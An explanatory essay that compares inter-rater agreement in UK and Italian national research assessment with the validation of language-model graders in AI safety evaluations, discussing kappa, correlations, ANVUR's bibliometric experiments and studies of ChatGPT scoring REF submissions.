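# Human agreement in national research assessment as a ceiling for model graders of safety evaluations

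## What is being compared, and what a ceiling could mean

National research assessment is the periodic grading of the research a country's universities produce. Panels of academics read articles, books and other outputs and grade each one on a short quality scale. Governments use the results to account for public spending on research and, in several countries, to allocate it. The reading takes many people a long time, so researchers have tested whether an automated score, built from citation counts or more recently from a language model, could replace some of it. They usually judge these scores against inter-rater agreement, which is how closely separate human assessors agree on the quality of the same work.

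AI safety researchers make much the same comparison. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model will produce harmful material or otherwise behave dangerously. It can generate far more responses than people have time to read, so a second language model, the model grader, labels them. Researchers often accept the grader if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The outcome of this agreement test can depend on a single figure, such as a kappa of 0.24 or an agreement rate of 82%.

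Some researchers regard human agreement as a fair bar for a machine. Others argue that a grader can do better than the people who check it, so their agreement doesn't limit its performance. Still others hold that informed people disagree on some questions for lasting reasons, and that there is no single limit to reach.

### How panels grade research

The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) ran in 2014 and 2021, and the next round ends in 2029. The REF guides the distribution of around £2 billion a year. According to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), 34 expert sub-panels, one per subject area, assess the submissions under the guidance of four main panels. Research outputs carry 55% of the overall result, case studies of impact beyond academia 25%, and evidence about the research environment 20%. Universities submitted 185,594 outputs to REF 2021.

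Assessors judge each output on originality, significance and rigour and give it one to four stars. Aberystwyth University's *REF Research Output Quality Criteria* labels four-star work world-leading, three-star internationally excellent, two-star internationally recognised and one-star nationally recognised. Work below one star is unclassified. REF 2029 (2026) announced in November that the four main panels will use a common set of criteria and definitions of each quality level in the coming round, which they had never done before. The quality they expect at each level stays the same.

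Panels differ in how they turn individual readers' opinions into a final grade. Dix's *Output Evaluation* describes the 2014 round from inside sub-panel 11, which covered computer science. An output typically had, at best, one expert reader and two non-experts, and less than 20% of the outputs allocated to Dix were in Dix's core area. The sub-panel deliberately spread its members' expertise this widely so that an algorithm could later normalise the scores. Other panels put far more weight on matching papers to specialists.

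Panels also calibrate their grading. In 2021, the sub-panels and main panels first graded sample material to agree on the boundaries between levels, and a group from all four main panels then reviewed a selection of it. REF 2021's *Summary report across the four main panels* (2022) concludes that the panels were drawing grade boundaries consistently. It gives no agreement statistic for that conclusion, so it provides no figure to compare with a model grader's.

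Citation counts played a minor part in REF 2021. Its *Panel criteria and working methods* (2019) set out expert review as the primary means of assessing outputs. All the medical and life science sub-panels, four of the six in the physical sciences and engineering, and the one for economics could consult citation data as one sign of academic significance. The other sub-panels did not use citation data.

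The funding bodies publish a profile for each submission, showing the share of work at each starred level in steps of one per cent. Outsiders cannot look up how many stars a particular article received, so the REF is an awkward source of reference labels (the human judgements against which researchers check a grader).

Language models will not grade outputs in REF 2029. The final rules limit AI to internal administrative processes and leave quality to human judgement, according to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), a summary for the consultancy Research Consulting. The funders want AI assessment tested before any use in the following round. Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the bodies that run the REF, called the REF "not the place to experiment", given the money at stake (*REF 'not the place' to experiment with AI assessment*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

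Italy went further towards automation, and did so earlier. Its exercise is the Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca (VQR), which the national evaluation agency ANVUR runs through panels of experts in each field. In the rounds covering 2004–2010 and 2011–2014, panels in the sciences graded many journal articles with an algorithm that combined an article's citations with a measure of its journal's standing. Other work went to peer review, usually by two outside reviewers, and the panel turned their opinions into a final class. There were four classes in the first round and five in the second, running from "excellent" down to "limited". ANVUR tied the classes to percentiles, with "excellent" meaning the top 20% of world output in the first round and the top 10% in the second. Because ANVUR used both methods, it could apply them to the same articles and compare the results.

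In either country, "the human grade" can mean one reader's first opinion or the grade a panel agreed on after discussion. Two first opinions will usually differ more than two grades reached through discussion. Comparing a model's agreement with panel grades to the agreement between two individual readers is therefore not like for like.

### How a safety evaluation uses a model grader

In a hypothetical but typical case, a laboratory wants to know how often a new model helps with dangerous requests. Its researchers write 500 prompts asking for such help, disguise each in ten ways, and collect 5,000 responses. They give a model grader each prompt and response, with written instructions on what counts as unsafe, and the grader labels each response safe or unsafe. The laboratory reports the share of unsafe labels as its main result.

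To check the grader, the researchers draw a sample of perhaps 300 responses and have two or three people label each one using the same instructions. The majority label serves as the reference. The researchers then measure how well the grader matches the reference and how well the people match each other. If the two figures are close, they let the grader label the other 4,700 responses alone.

Grading safety evaluations is similar in form to research assessment. In both, several readers judge each item on a short scale, their judgements are combined, and a machine has to match the result. But safety evaluations often contain far more safe responses than unsafe ones, and some common measures of agreement give misleading results when one label dominates.

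### What the measures record, and what they miss

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read, and it takes no account of how often they would have matched by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise if each rater kept the same overall label frequencies but assigned labels at random:

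κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Suppose two people label 100 responses. Both call 90 of them safe and 2 unsafe. They disagree on the other 8, with each person calling four of them unsafe. They therefore agree on 92%. Each has called 94 responses safe and 6 unsafe, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 89%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. This low figure reflects real disagreement about which responses are unsafe, since each person agreed with only two of the six that the other called unsafe.

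A grader that labels every response safe would agree with either of these people 94% of the time, which is more often than they agree with each other. But it would never find an unsafe response, and its kappa would be zero.

Kappa has two problems of its own. First, it depends on how common each label is. If the same two people had agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe responses and split on 8, their agreement would again be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84, because they would be expected to agree by chance on only half of the responses. Kappas from samples with different shares of unsafe responses are therefore hard to compare. Second, when one label is rare, a few changed labels can shift kappa a lot. In the original example, if each person had changed one "safe" to "unsafe" to match the other, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54, with only two of the two hundred labels changed.

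An agreement rate of 82% and a kappa of 0.24 can therefore describe the same situation. If two people rate 100 responses, agree that 77 are safe and 5 are unsafe, and split on the other 18, nine each way, their agreement rate is 82% and their kappa is about 0.25. A reader who sees only the percentage will think better of these raters than one who sees only the kappa.

When a scale has more than two grades, plain kappa treats a disagreement between four stars and three the same as a disagreement between four stars and one. Weighted kappa assigns each pair of grades a penalty that grows with the distance between them, divides the average observed penalty by the average expected from chance, and subtracts the result from 1. With linear weights, a three-level disagreement carries three times the penalty of a one-level disagreement, and with quadratic weights, nine times. The choice of weights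 can change the result considerably, so a weighted kappa reported without its weights is hard to interpret.

The correction for chance still matters on longer scales, such as the one used for research grades. In REF 2021's staff-weighted average, 35.9% of outputs earned four stars, 46.8% three, 15.4% two and 1.6% one, with 0.3% unclassified. Two assessors who drew grades at random in those proportions would match exactly 37% of the time and land within one level of each other 86% of the time. A finding that a model comes "within one star" of the panel on most papers is therefore very weak evidence by itself that the model grades well.

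Correlations measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks, so only the order counts. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither falls when a grader scores every response too high by the same amount. If people rate four responses for harm as 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the grader gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1 even though every one of the grader's scores is a point too high.

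| Measure | Value in this example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | Matches due to chance; the size of a miss |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | The size of a miss |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.33 | Whether the grader errs high or low |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | Whether the grader errs high or low |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | A constant shift or a stretched scale |
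| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | Everything except order |

For the same grader and the same four responses, the statistics in the table range from below zero to perfect. If the laboratory treats a score of 4 or more as unsafe, the people flag one response and the grader flags two, one of them a false alarm. If the two sets of scores were swapped, the grader would miss one of two unsafe responses, but every value in the table would stay the same. Percentage agreement and plain kappa do not show the direction of an error either. In a safety evaluation, a false alarm and a miss are seldom equally serious, but these statistics treat them alike.

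Correlations also depend on how much the items vary in quality. In 2021, more than four fifths of outputs fell in the top two levels. When scores are this close together, small differences of opinion change the ranking, and the correlation between assessors is lower than the same people would reach on a more varied set of outputs.

None of these measures tests validity, that is, whether a score captures what it should. Two raters who share a mistake agree perfectly.

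### Three meanings of "ceiling"

"Ceiling" most often means the level of agreement between one human and another. If two assessors of the same papers correlate at 0.50, then 0.50 is the human level, and a model that correlates with an assessor at 0.50 has matched it. Psychometricians call this figure single-rater reliability. It is measured on particular people following particular instructions, and better training or a clearer scale can raise it.

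A ceiling can also be the highest correlation mathematically attainable with a noisy reference. Human scores contain error, so even an error-free grader would not match them perfectly. It would still match them better than a second human does, because the second human's scores also contain error. If assessors' scores correlate at 0.50 and their errors are independent, the highest attainable correlation with one assessor's scores is about 0.71. This limit is higher when the reference is the average of several assessors' scores.

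People also call a grader "good enough" or "at human level" when they mean that it is accurate enough for a particular use. The required accuracy is strictly a floor, and it depends on the use. The two people who disagreed on 8 of 100 responses each reported that 6% were unsafe. Either of them would be adequate for a laboratory that wants only the overall rate, but both may be inadequate for one that wants to send every unsafe response to an investigator, because they mostly picked different responses.

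Part of the dispute over model graders comes from confusing these meanings. Suppose a researcher finds that assessors correlate with each other at 0.50 and that a model also correlates with them at 0.50, and writes that the model has reached the ceiling. That is correct if "ceiling" means the human level. A reader who takes it to mean the highest attainable correlation will conclude that no better grader is possible, although a grader could still reach 0.71. Another reader will conclude that the model is ready for use, which neither correlation can establish. Critics can also confuse the meanings, by arguing that 0.50 is too low for the task because a grader could in principle score higher.

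## Reviewer agreement as the test for an automated score in Italy's research assessment

Italy's national research assessment, the VQR, is a precedent for treating human agreement as a fair bar for a machine. To score departments and universities, the evaluation agency ANVUR added up grades from its citation-based algorithm and grades from reviewers. The totals are comparable only if an article would receive much the same grade by either method. ANVUR tested this twice, and both times it defended the algorithm partly by arguing that the algorithm's grades agreed with peer review at least as well as reviewers agreed with each other.

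### How ANVUR ran the two experiments

*On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2020) describes the design of both experiments. For the 2004–2010 round, ANVUR drew a random sample of 9,199 articles from the 99,005 journal articles submitted in the fields that used citation data. For 2011–2014, it drew 7,667 from 77,159. Each sample included about a tenth of the articles in every field. Two panel members each independently chose an anonymous reviewer, and the two reviewers graded the article separately, using the same classes as the algorithm. The panel then settled on a final peer grade. In most fields of the first experiment, a formula combined the two reviewers' scores.

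The algorithm returned no class when an article's citations and its journal's standing conflicted, as with a rarely cited article in a prestigious journal. In the real assessment, such articles went to reviewers. In the first sample, 1,602 articles (17%) received no class. Economics and statistics had no such cases because the panel there gave each article the class of its journal.

The first experiment ran alongside the assessment, so reviewers in most fields could not tell an experimental article from an ordinary one. The second began after the assessment had ended, and reviewers knew they were taking part. Some refused, which left 503 articles without both reviews. In the medical sample, 15% of articles lacked a review, compared with 1% in the physics sample. It is therefore less certain that the second experiment's results hold for the whole population of articles.

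ANVUR preferred a weighted kappa with its own weights. In the first experiment, it took these from the points that each class earned in the assessment: 1 for excellent, 0.8 for good, 0.5 for acceptable and 0 for limited. A split between excellent and good counted as 80% of full agreement, and a split between acceptable and limited as 50%, although the classes in each pair are adjacent. Baccini and colleagues find these weights counter-intuitive and note that they tend to produce higher kappas than linear weights. They still used them so that their results would be comparable with ANVUR's.

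### ANVUR's argument

In *Bibliometric and peer review methods for research evaluation*, Cicero, Malgarini and two colleagues (2013), three of whom worked at ANVUR, set out the agency's reasoning for the first experiment. They reported a kappa of 0.38 between the algorithm and the final peer grade, and 0.33 between the two reviewers. With linear weights, the figures were 0.32 and 0.29. They called the agreement between the methods more than adequate, and concluded that it fully justified using both methods because it slightly exceeded the agreement between reviewers.

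Ancaiani, Anfossi and colleagues (2015) argued in *Evaluating scientific research in Italy* that pairing peer review with the algorithm could count as "more reliable than the usual practice" of pooling several reviewers' opinions of the same article. In its 2017 report on the second experiment, ANVUR called the agreement between the algorithm and peer review "modest but significant". It stressed that this agreement "is always higher than the one existing between the two individual peer reviews" (translated by Baccini and colleagues).

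"Always" is slightly too strong even on ANVUR's published figures. In psychology the kappa was 0.24 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the reviewers, and in economics and statistics it was 0.31 for both. These differences are far smaller than the margins of error, so they do little to weaken the general claim.

A separate argument in the ANVUR papers is much weaker. Ancaiani and colleagues took the fact that every kappa was significantly different from zero as a sign of "fundamental agreement". Baccini and De Nicolao (2017), in *A letter on Ancaiani et al. ‘Evaluating scientific research in Italy’*, correctly replied that this confuses statistical with practical significance. This kind of test shows only whether the algorithm does better than chance, and with thousands of articles even a very low kappa will be statistically significant.

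### What the raw data showed

Critics had asked for ANVUR's article-level data as early as 2014. After the agency released them in 2019, Baccini and colleagues recalculated all the results and corrected the confidence intervals, which ANVUR had computed without allowing for how it drew its samples.

| Weighted kappa, all fields together | 2004–2010 | 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer against reviewer, all articles | 0.27 | 0.24 |
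| Reviewer against reviewer, only articles the algorithm could classify | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Reviewer against reviewer, only inconclusive articles | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Algorithm against final peer grade, only articles it could classify | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Algorithm against final peer grade, inconclusive and missing cases counted as failures | 0.23 | 0.21 |

For the first experiment, ANVUR applied the wrong weights to the algorithm's kappa in economics and to the reviewers' kappas in economics and in agricultural and veterinary sciences. In a published reply, ANVUR staff attributed the mistakes to a "factual error in editing of the table" and issued corrected values. The overall kappas also fell, from 0.38 to 0.34 for the algorithm and from 0.33 to 0.28 for the reviewers. Both fell by about the same amount, so ANVUR's comparison still held.

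Reviewers agreed much more in some fields than in others. In the first experiment, their kappa ranged from 0.17 in agricultural and veterinary sciences to 0.39 in economics and statistics, with mathematics and informatics second highest at 0.33. In the second, it ranged from 0.09 in civil engineering, where the sample was small and the margin of error wide, to 0.31 in economics and statistics. A grader that only matched the overall figure of 0.24 would therefore exceed the reviewers' agreement in some fields and fall below it in others.

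These figures are low in absolute terms. In the first experiment, the two reviewers chose the same class for 40% of the articles and differed by two or three classes on 22%. Random assignment with the same mix of grades would have matched on 28%. Baccini and colleagues use a textbook guideline under which a kappa up to 0.20 is poor and one between 0.20 and 0.40 is weak. They conclude that the algorithm's agreement with peer review is at most weak in the sciences and that the experiments do not validate ANVUR's mixed system.

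Agreement between reviewers is also weak by the same guideline. Baccini and colleagues accept this, and write that uncertainty within peer review is of the same order as uncertainty between peer review and the algorithm. Much of the dispute is therefore about the standard and not the data. ANVUR measured the algorithm against the agreement reviewers reach with each other, while its critics measured it against a fixed scale. ANVUR's standard is the relevant one if the alternative to the algorithm is one more reviewer. But it can only show that the algorithm is no worse than a reviewer, and with a kappa of 0.27, it is unclear whether a single reviewer's grade is worth much.

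The critics also object that the algorithm's disagreements with peer review mostly ran in one direction, an objection that does not depend on any scale. Cicero and colleagues had themselves reported that the algorithm gave higher scores than the reviewers. On the articles it could classify, it averaged 0.77 points against 0.63 for peer review. Its average was higher in every field, although the gap in economics and statistics was too small to be significant. Of the 4,419 articles it rated excellent, only 28% also received a final peer grade of excellent. The two reviewers often disagreed with each other, but neither gave consistently higher scores, and each averaged 0.65.

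Cicero and colleagues thought the gap unsurprising because reviewers avoid the extreme classes, many academics reserve "excellent" for about the top 10% of work when the rules said 20%, and universities could pick articles they knew the algorithm would rate highly. All three explanations are plausible, but whatever the cause, a field that sends more of its articles to reviewers will tend to score lower for that reason alone. The share of articles with an inconclusive result ranged from 0.9% to 26.5% across fields in the first round. Testing agreement with kappa alone would not reveal this problem. The most recent exercise, for 2020–2024, relies mainly on peer review in which reviewers may consult citation data, according to the Research on Research Institute.

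### The articles that ANVUR left out

ANVUR calculated its kappas only on articles that the algorithm could classify, which left 7,597 of the 9,199 articles in the first experiment. The second experiment also lost articles without full reviews, leaving 6,041 of 7,667. Cicero and colleagues reported the exclusion for the first experiment in October 2013, although Baccini and colleagues write that the agency did not disclose it. Ancaiani and colleagues later presented the results as if they covered the full sample.

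Excluding the articles that the algorithm could not classify matters if reviewers also find them hard to judge. Reviewers did in the first experiment, where they reached a kappa of 0.28 on articles with a clear algorithmic class and only 0.19 on the inconclusive ones, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The pattern is doubtful in the second experiment, where the gap was much smaller (0.24 against 0.20) and reviewers agreed more on the inconclusive articles in mathematics, agricultural and veterinary sciences, and civil engineering.

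It is harder to establish how far the exclusion raised the algorithm's own figure, because nobody knows what class it would have given to an article it could not classify. Baccini and colleagues tried two corrections. One uses the omitted articles only to re-estimate how much agreement chance would produce, and the kappas rise slightly, to 0.36 and 0.27. The other keeps every omitted article in the total but gives it no credit for agreement, and the kappas fall to 0.23 and 0.21, below the reviewers' 0.27 and 0.24.

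Baccini and colleagues say that the claim by Ancaiani and colleagues fails once the estimates cover the proper set of articles. Their conclusion holds only under the stricter correction, which counts every inconclusive article as a failure and puts the reviewers ahead in seven of the ten fields of the first experiment. If one only replaces the reviewers' agreement with the full-sample figure and leaves the algorithm's figure unchanged, the algorithm is still ahead in eight fields.

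Whether to count the algorithm's inconclusive cases depends on how it is used. In the VQR, reviewers decided those cases, so it is reasonable to judge the algorithm there on the articles it graded. Anyone who wants to replace reviewers altogether has to count the inconclusive cases too. The 2017 letter by Baccini and De Nicolao instead treated "inconclusive" as a fifth class. To match, it counted peer review as inconclusive wherever the two reviewers were at least two classes apart. Unweighted kappa was then 0.16 for the algorithm against peer review and 0.17 for reviewer against reviewer. The letter describes agreement between reviewers as systematically higher, but its own figures show a tie in medicine and higher agreement between the algorithm and peer review in two other fields.

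### Why economics stood apart

In the first experiment, the journal-based class and the final peer grade agreed with a kappa of 0.54 in economics and statistics, well above every other field. Bertocchi, Gambardella and colleagues (2013), who had run the panel, published the result separately in *Bibliometric Evaluation vs. Informed Peer Review*. They reported that the two methods gave the same class for 53% of the 590 articles, while the two reviewers did so for 45%, and described the methods as "close substitutes".

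Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), in *Reply to the comment of Bertocchi et al*, attribute the high figure to the way the panel ran its part of the experiment. The panel had announced that it would grade all journal articles by journal class and also send a sample to reviewers. A reviewer who received an article from a listed journal could therefore infer that it was part of the experiment. The reviewers also had the panel's list of journal classes, so they knew the grade ANVUR would compare with theirs. The panel members who had drawn up the list chose the reviewers and decided the final grade when reviewers disagreed, which happened for 326 of the 590 articles.

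The panel rejected this account. It attributed the difference to the assessment methods in its field, such as better journal indicators and a list that authors saw only after submitting their work. It added that the list was incomplete, that more than a thousand journal articles went to peer review, and that panel members had in effect graded at most 15 of the sampled papers themselves. Baccini and De Nicolao answered each point using ANVUR's own records, which show that a panel group decided the final grade of every article that went to review. They objected that the design could not rule out someone steering the results, though they did not accuse anyone of doing so.

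The second experiment gives some evidence for the critics' explanation over the panel's. Economics and statistics followed the same procedure as every other field this time, and their kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.31, level with the agreement between their reviewers. Part of the fall came from ANVUR's move from four classes to five, and agreement dropped in most fields. But overall kappa fell only from 0.34 to 0.26, and the fall in economics and statistics was almost three times as large.

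### Whether reviewers saw the citation data

If reviewers know an article's citation record when they grade it, their grades are not independent of an algorithm that uses the same record. Baccini and De Nicolao report that in the first experiment, reviewers in all fields received the available indicators along with the article. Bertocchi and colleagues confirm that economics reviewers received the journal list with impact factors.

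The sources conflict on whether reviewers in the second experiment had the indicators. Baccini and colleagues write that ANVUR organised peer review identically in both rounds, which implies that they did. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020), in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level*, state that ANVUR did not give reviewers the indicators for the sampled articles. Their statement is better evidence because it concerns the experiment specifically, while the other passage describes the assessment in general, and because Malgarini and Sarlo both worked at ANVUR. Reviewers still knew where each article had appeared and could have looked up its citations.

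Bertocchi and colleagues accepted that journal rank had probably influenced their reviewers, but argued that it was not the leading factor. Their evidence was that the overall score was as closely related to the scores for originality and relevance as it was to the score for international standing, which they thought most open to influence from journal rankings. This is weak support, since a reviewer impressed by a journal may well give an article higher scores on all three.

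Shared information makes reviewers agree more with the algorithm and more with each other. ANVUR compares these two levels of agreement, so the net effect on the gap between them is unknown. In a safety evaluation, the equivalent mistake would be to let people see the model grader's label before they choose their own.

### Comparing like with like

ANVUR's comparison has a flaw that better data would not fix. It checked the algorithm against the final peer grade, which drew on two reviewers, but checked each reviewer against only one other reviewer. The final grade is easier to match because some of the two reviewers' individual errors cancel out, so anything that tracks the article's quality will match the grade better than it matches either opinion alone.

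The size of this advantage is easy to estimate for correlations. Suppose that any two reviewers correlate at r. A third reviewer, exactly as good as the others, will also correlate at r with each of them, but with the average of their two scores the correlation will be

r / √((1 + r) / 2)

If any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.28, a third reviewer's scores correlate with the average of the other two at 0.35, and if they correlate at 0.24, the figure is 0.30. These figures are only a rough guide to the Italian data, because a weighted kappa is not a correlation and the final peer grade was not always a simple average. On the articles that the algorithm could classify, the reviewers' kappas were 0.28 and 0.24, and the algorithm's were 0.34 and 0.26. By this estimate, the algorithm did about as well as a third reviewer would have done in the first experiment and somewhat worse in the second.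 ANVUR stressed the algorithm's small lead over the reviewers, but that lead is no larger than would result from comparing the algorithm with the combined peer grade and the reviewers only with each other. Ancaiani and colleagues rely on the same lead to claim that the algorithm makes a better partner than a second reviewer.

Checking one of the two reviewers against the final grade would not have solved the problem, because that reviewer's opinion helped determine the grade. A fair test scores the machine and a human against the same reference, on the same items and with the same statistic, and the human must have had no part in making the reference. Safety researchers can break this rule just as easily. Suppose a laboratory uses the majority label of three people as its reference, and a model grader matches it 85% of the time, while any two of the three people match each other 82% of the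 time. These figures don't show that the grader is as good as a person, let alone better. The laboratory would need to know how often a fourth person matches the majority.

### A test against the same reviewer

Traag and colleagues applied the rule to the second experiment. For each article, they randomly picked one of the two reviewers to be reviewer 2. They then made separate predictions of reviewer 2's score from the other reviewer's score, the article's citations, and the citation record of its journal. Every prediction had the same target, so the errors can be compared directly.

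Traag and colleagues worked with the reviewers' original marks instead of the five classes. Reviewers had given between 1 and 10 points each for originality, rigour and impact, so an article's total ran from 3 to 30. The prediction came from a statistical model in which each article has an underlying value that review scores and citation counts both reflect, with some random error. They fitted the model on four fifths of the institutions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every institution had been tested.

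For individual articles, the average error was about 4 to 6 points, whether the prediction came from citations, the journal or the other reviewer. Agreement was better in physics than in economics and statistics. Errors were smaller for whole institutions because some of them cancel out. Traag and colleagues conclude that low agreement between an indicator and a single reviewer is "no reason to reject the use of bibliometric indicators", though they name other possible reasons, including bias and the incentives that indicators create for researchers. This is a more careful version of ANVUR's argument, and it holds despite the objection about unequal references. It supports the claim that the algorithm does as well as a reviewer, but not that it does better.

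Matching one reviewer's accuracy does not make an indicator good, because one reviewer's score is a poor guide to an article's value. The fitted model puts reviewers' random error slightly above the true spread of value between articles at the same institution. Two weak predictors can easily have similar errors, because neither improves much on giving every article the same middle score. If scores were spread evenly from 3 to 30, that guess would miss by 7 points on average, and by less if real scores bunched in the middle.

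The benchmark was also a single reviewer, and real assessments normally use more. Traag and colleagues calculated how the expected error would change with more reviewers for one hypothetical article whose underlying value is fixed. With one reviewer, the expected error is almost 3 points. A second cuts it to about 2, a third to 1.7 and a fourth to 1.5. Reaching 1 point would take about eight reviewers in all, because the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their number. These figures come from the model rather than an experiment, and Traag and colleagues recommend testing them with more than two reviewers per article.

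By this estimate, most of the practical gain from adding reviewers comes with the second, and the VQR already used two. An indicator that is only as good as one reviewer would then produce worse grades than the procedure it was meant to replace.

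## How language models compare with assessors of UK research

Traag and colleagues could test citations against a reviewer because they had two reviewers' marks for each article. Researchers who test language models on UK research rarely have comparable data. As a matter of policy, the REF's organisers destroyed the grades of individual outputs before publishing the 2021 results. Researchers have instead used the average grade of the submitting department, a panel's published score for a whole document, one university school's internal ratings, and the scores of grant reviewers. The meaning of a correlation with a model's scores depends on which of these measures they used.

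Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield wrote or co-wrote every study described here. Many use the same articles and nearly the same instructions to the models, so their similar results are weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

### The department average as a stand-in for the grade

Researchers calculate each department's average grade from its published REF profile and assign that average to every article the department submitted. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025) gives the example of a department where 90% of outputs earned four stars and 10% earned three, so each of its articles counts as 3.9. The model receives an article's title and abstract, with a lightly adapted version of the REF's instructions to assessors, and returns a score from one to four stars. The researchers then correlate the model's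 scores with the department averages, usually within one field. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024) applies the same method to impact case studies.

Using a department's average in place of each article's own grade lowers the correlation, because articles from the same department vary in quality. For example, suppose two departments submit 100 articles each. The first earns four stars for 60 articles and three stars for 40, and the second earns four stars for 40 and three stars for 60. The department averages are 3.6 and 3.4, and the grades from a model that graded every article correctly would have a correlation of only 0.20 with those averages. If the first department had 90 four-star articles and the second had 10, with the rest still earning three stars, the correlation would be 0.80.

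As long as a model's errors have nothing to do with which department an article comes from, the relationship is

r(model, department average) = r(model, article grade) × r(article grade, department average)

The last term is the correlation that a model would reach by reproducing every grade. It depends on how much departments differ compared with how much articles differ within them. This term is the same for every model within a field, so the model that correlates best with the averages should also correlate best with the missing grades. Because the term varies between fields, a higher correlation in chemistry than in law does not show that the model grades chemistry better.

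For the same reason, these correlations are not comparable with figures for agreement between assessors. If a model correlates with department averages at 0.24 and two assessors correlate with each other at 0.24, the model has not matched the assessors, because their correlation is between two opinions of the same article, while the model's is between an opinion of one article and the average for many. The comparable human figure would be the correlation between an additional assessor's grades and the same department averages, which none of these studies could measure.

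The department average can also make a model look better than it is. A model that recognised each article's department and returned that department's average would correlate perfectly with the reference without judging any articles. A model could plausibly do this to some extent, because departments differ in topics and writing style. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, found that long and complex abstracts are more closely associated with ChatGPT's scores than with REF scores in many fields. REF profiles are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

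An early study by Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, shows how large these effects might be. They took up to 200 articles in each of the REF's 34 fields, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest, and had ChatGPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, score each article 30 times. The correlations ran from −0.12 in clinical medicine to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. Thelwall and Yaghi also estimated how well a perfect model would do in each field, by drawing grades at random from each department's published profile. In many fields, ChatGPT came very close to that estimate. Taken at face value, this would mean ChatGPT ranked articles almost exactly as the assessors did, which Thelwall and Yaghi call implausible.

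In psychology, the model could have separated articles from the highest- and lowest-scoring departments well simply by giving laboratory research higher scores. The top department's articles were neuroscience from Imperial College London, while those from the lowest-scoring departments included social science, such as a study of psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic. Thelwall and Yaghi acknowledge that taking articles only from these extremes also raised the correlations. The correlation of 0.78 is therefore a poor guide to how closely the model agrees with assessors.

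### Results for journal articles

Later studies used most of the articles submitted to the REF, and the correlations were lower. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) covered 107,212 articles. Scores from ChatGPT-4o correlated positively with department averages in 33 of the 34 fields, and significantly in 31. They correlated more strongly than long-term citation rates did in 21 fields, with physics the clearest exception.

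Thelwall (2025), in *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?*, tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that users can download and run on their own computers. Across 104,187 articles, the average correlation, weighted by field size, was 0.285 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.252 for ChatGPT-4o-mini and 0.239 for Gemma. Gemma was not far behind the other two, but these correlations don't show whether any of the three models is close to a human assessor.

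Comparing whole departments gives a much higher figure. *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) added ChatGPT-5 mini, which had stronger correlations than the earlier models. Its correlations with REF scores reached 0.905 for departmental averages. Averaging over a department's articles cancels much of the error in the individual scores, as it did for whole institutions in Italy. A model can therefore rank departments very well even if its scores for individual articles are unreliable.

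Thelwall and Mohammadi checked the department averages against a second reference, Thelwall's own grades for individual articles. They drew 500 articles from each of six fields in health and the life sciences, 2,780 in all after removing overlaps, and Thelwall graded every one before the models did. The best single model's scores correlated at 0.427 with Thelwall's grades and at 0.339 with the department averages. The gap was widest in clinical medicine, where the correlations were 0.36 and 0.17. In psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, the correlation with department averages was the higher of the two, at 0.54 against 0.49. Because the gap varies in size and direction between fields, no fixed correction can turn a correlation with department averages into one with article grades.

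Thelwall's grades are also an imperfect reference, because Thelwall is not an expert in any of the six fields and one person's grades cannot show how closely two people would agree. Thelwall and Mohammadi say that a measure of human agreement would be useful, but that no large multidisciplinary dataset contains several experts' scores for published articles. ANVUR's data nearly fit this description, but they cover Italian submissions and use a different grading scale.

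### Scores for the document itself

For one part of the REF, researchers can compare a model's scores with the panels' own scores instead of a substitute. Departments submit environment statements describing their strategy, staff, income and facilities, and the REF publishes the panel's score for each department's environment. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o-mini on 1,872 of these statements. The rank correlation between its scores and the panels' was above 0.7 in 14 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. The paper also tested newer models on all 58 statements in the field that covers communication, media and library studies. ChatGPT-5 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for ChatGPT-4o-mini and 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

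These correlations are higher partly because the reference score belongs to the document that the model read, and the task may also be easier. Kousha and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which a statement's topics, together with research income, doctoral degrees and staff numbers, accounted for about 69% of the variation in panel scores. A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to about 66% of the variation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the earlier analysis covered all fields, but they suggest that a model could reach a correlation this high by tracking a department's topics and resources. Consistent with this, ChatGPT-5's reports cited funding as a weakness in all 29 of the statements that averaged 3.5 or less.

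The method failed in clinical medicine, where ChatGPT-4o-mini gave the top score to 23 of 31 departments and the panel gave it to four. The rank correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Kousha and colleagues note that nobody knows how closely experts would agree with each other on these statements, so there is no human figure to compare with even the correlation of 0.81.

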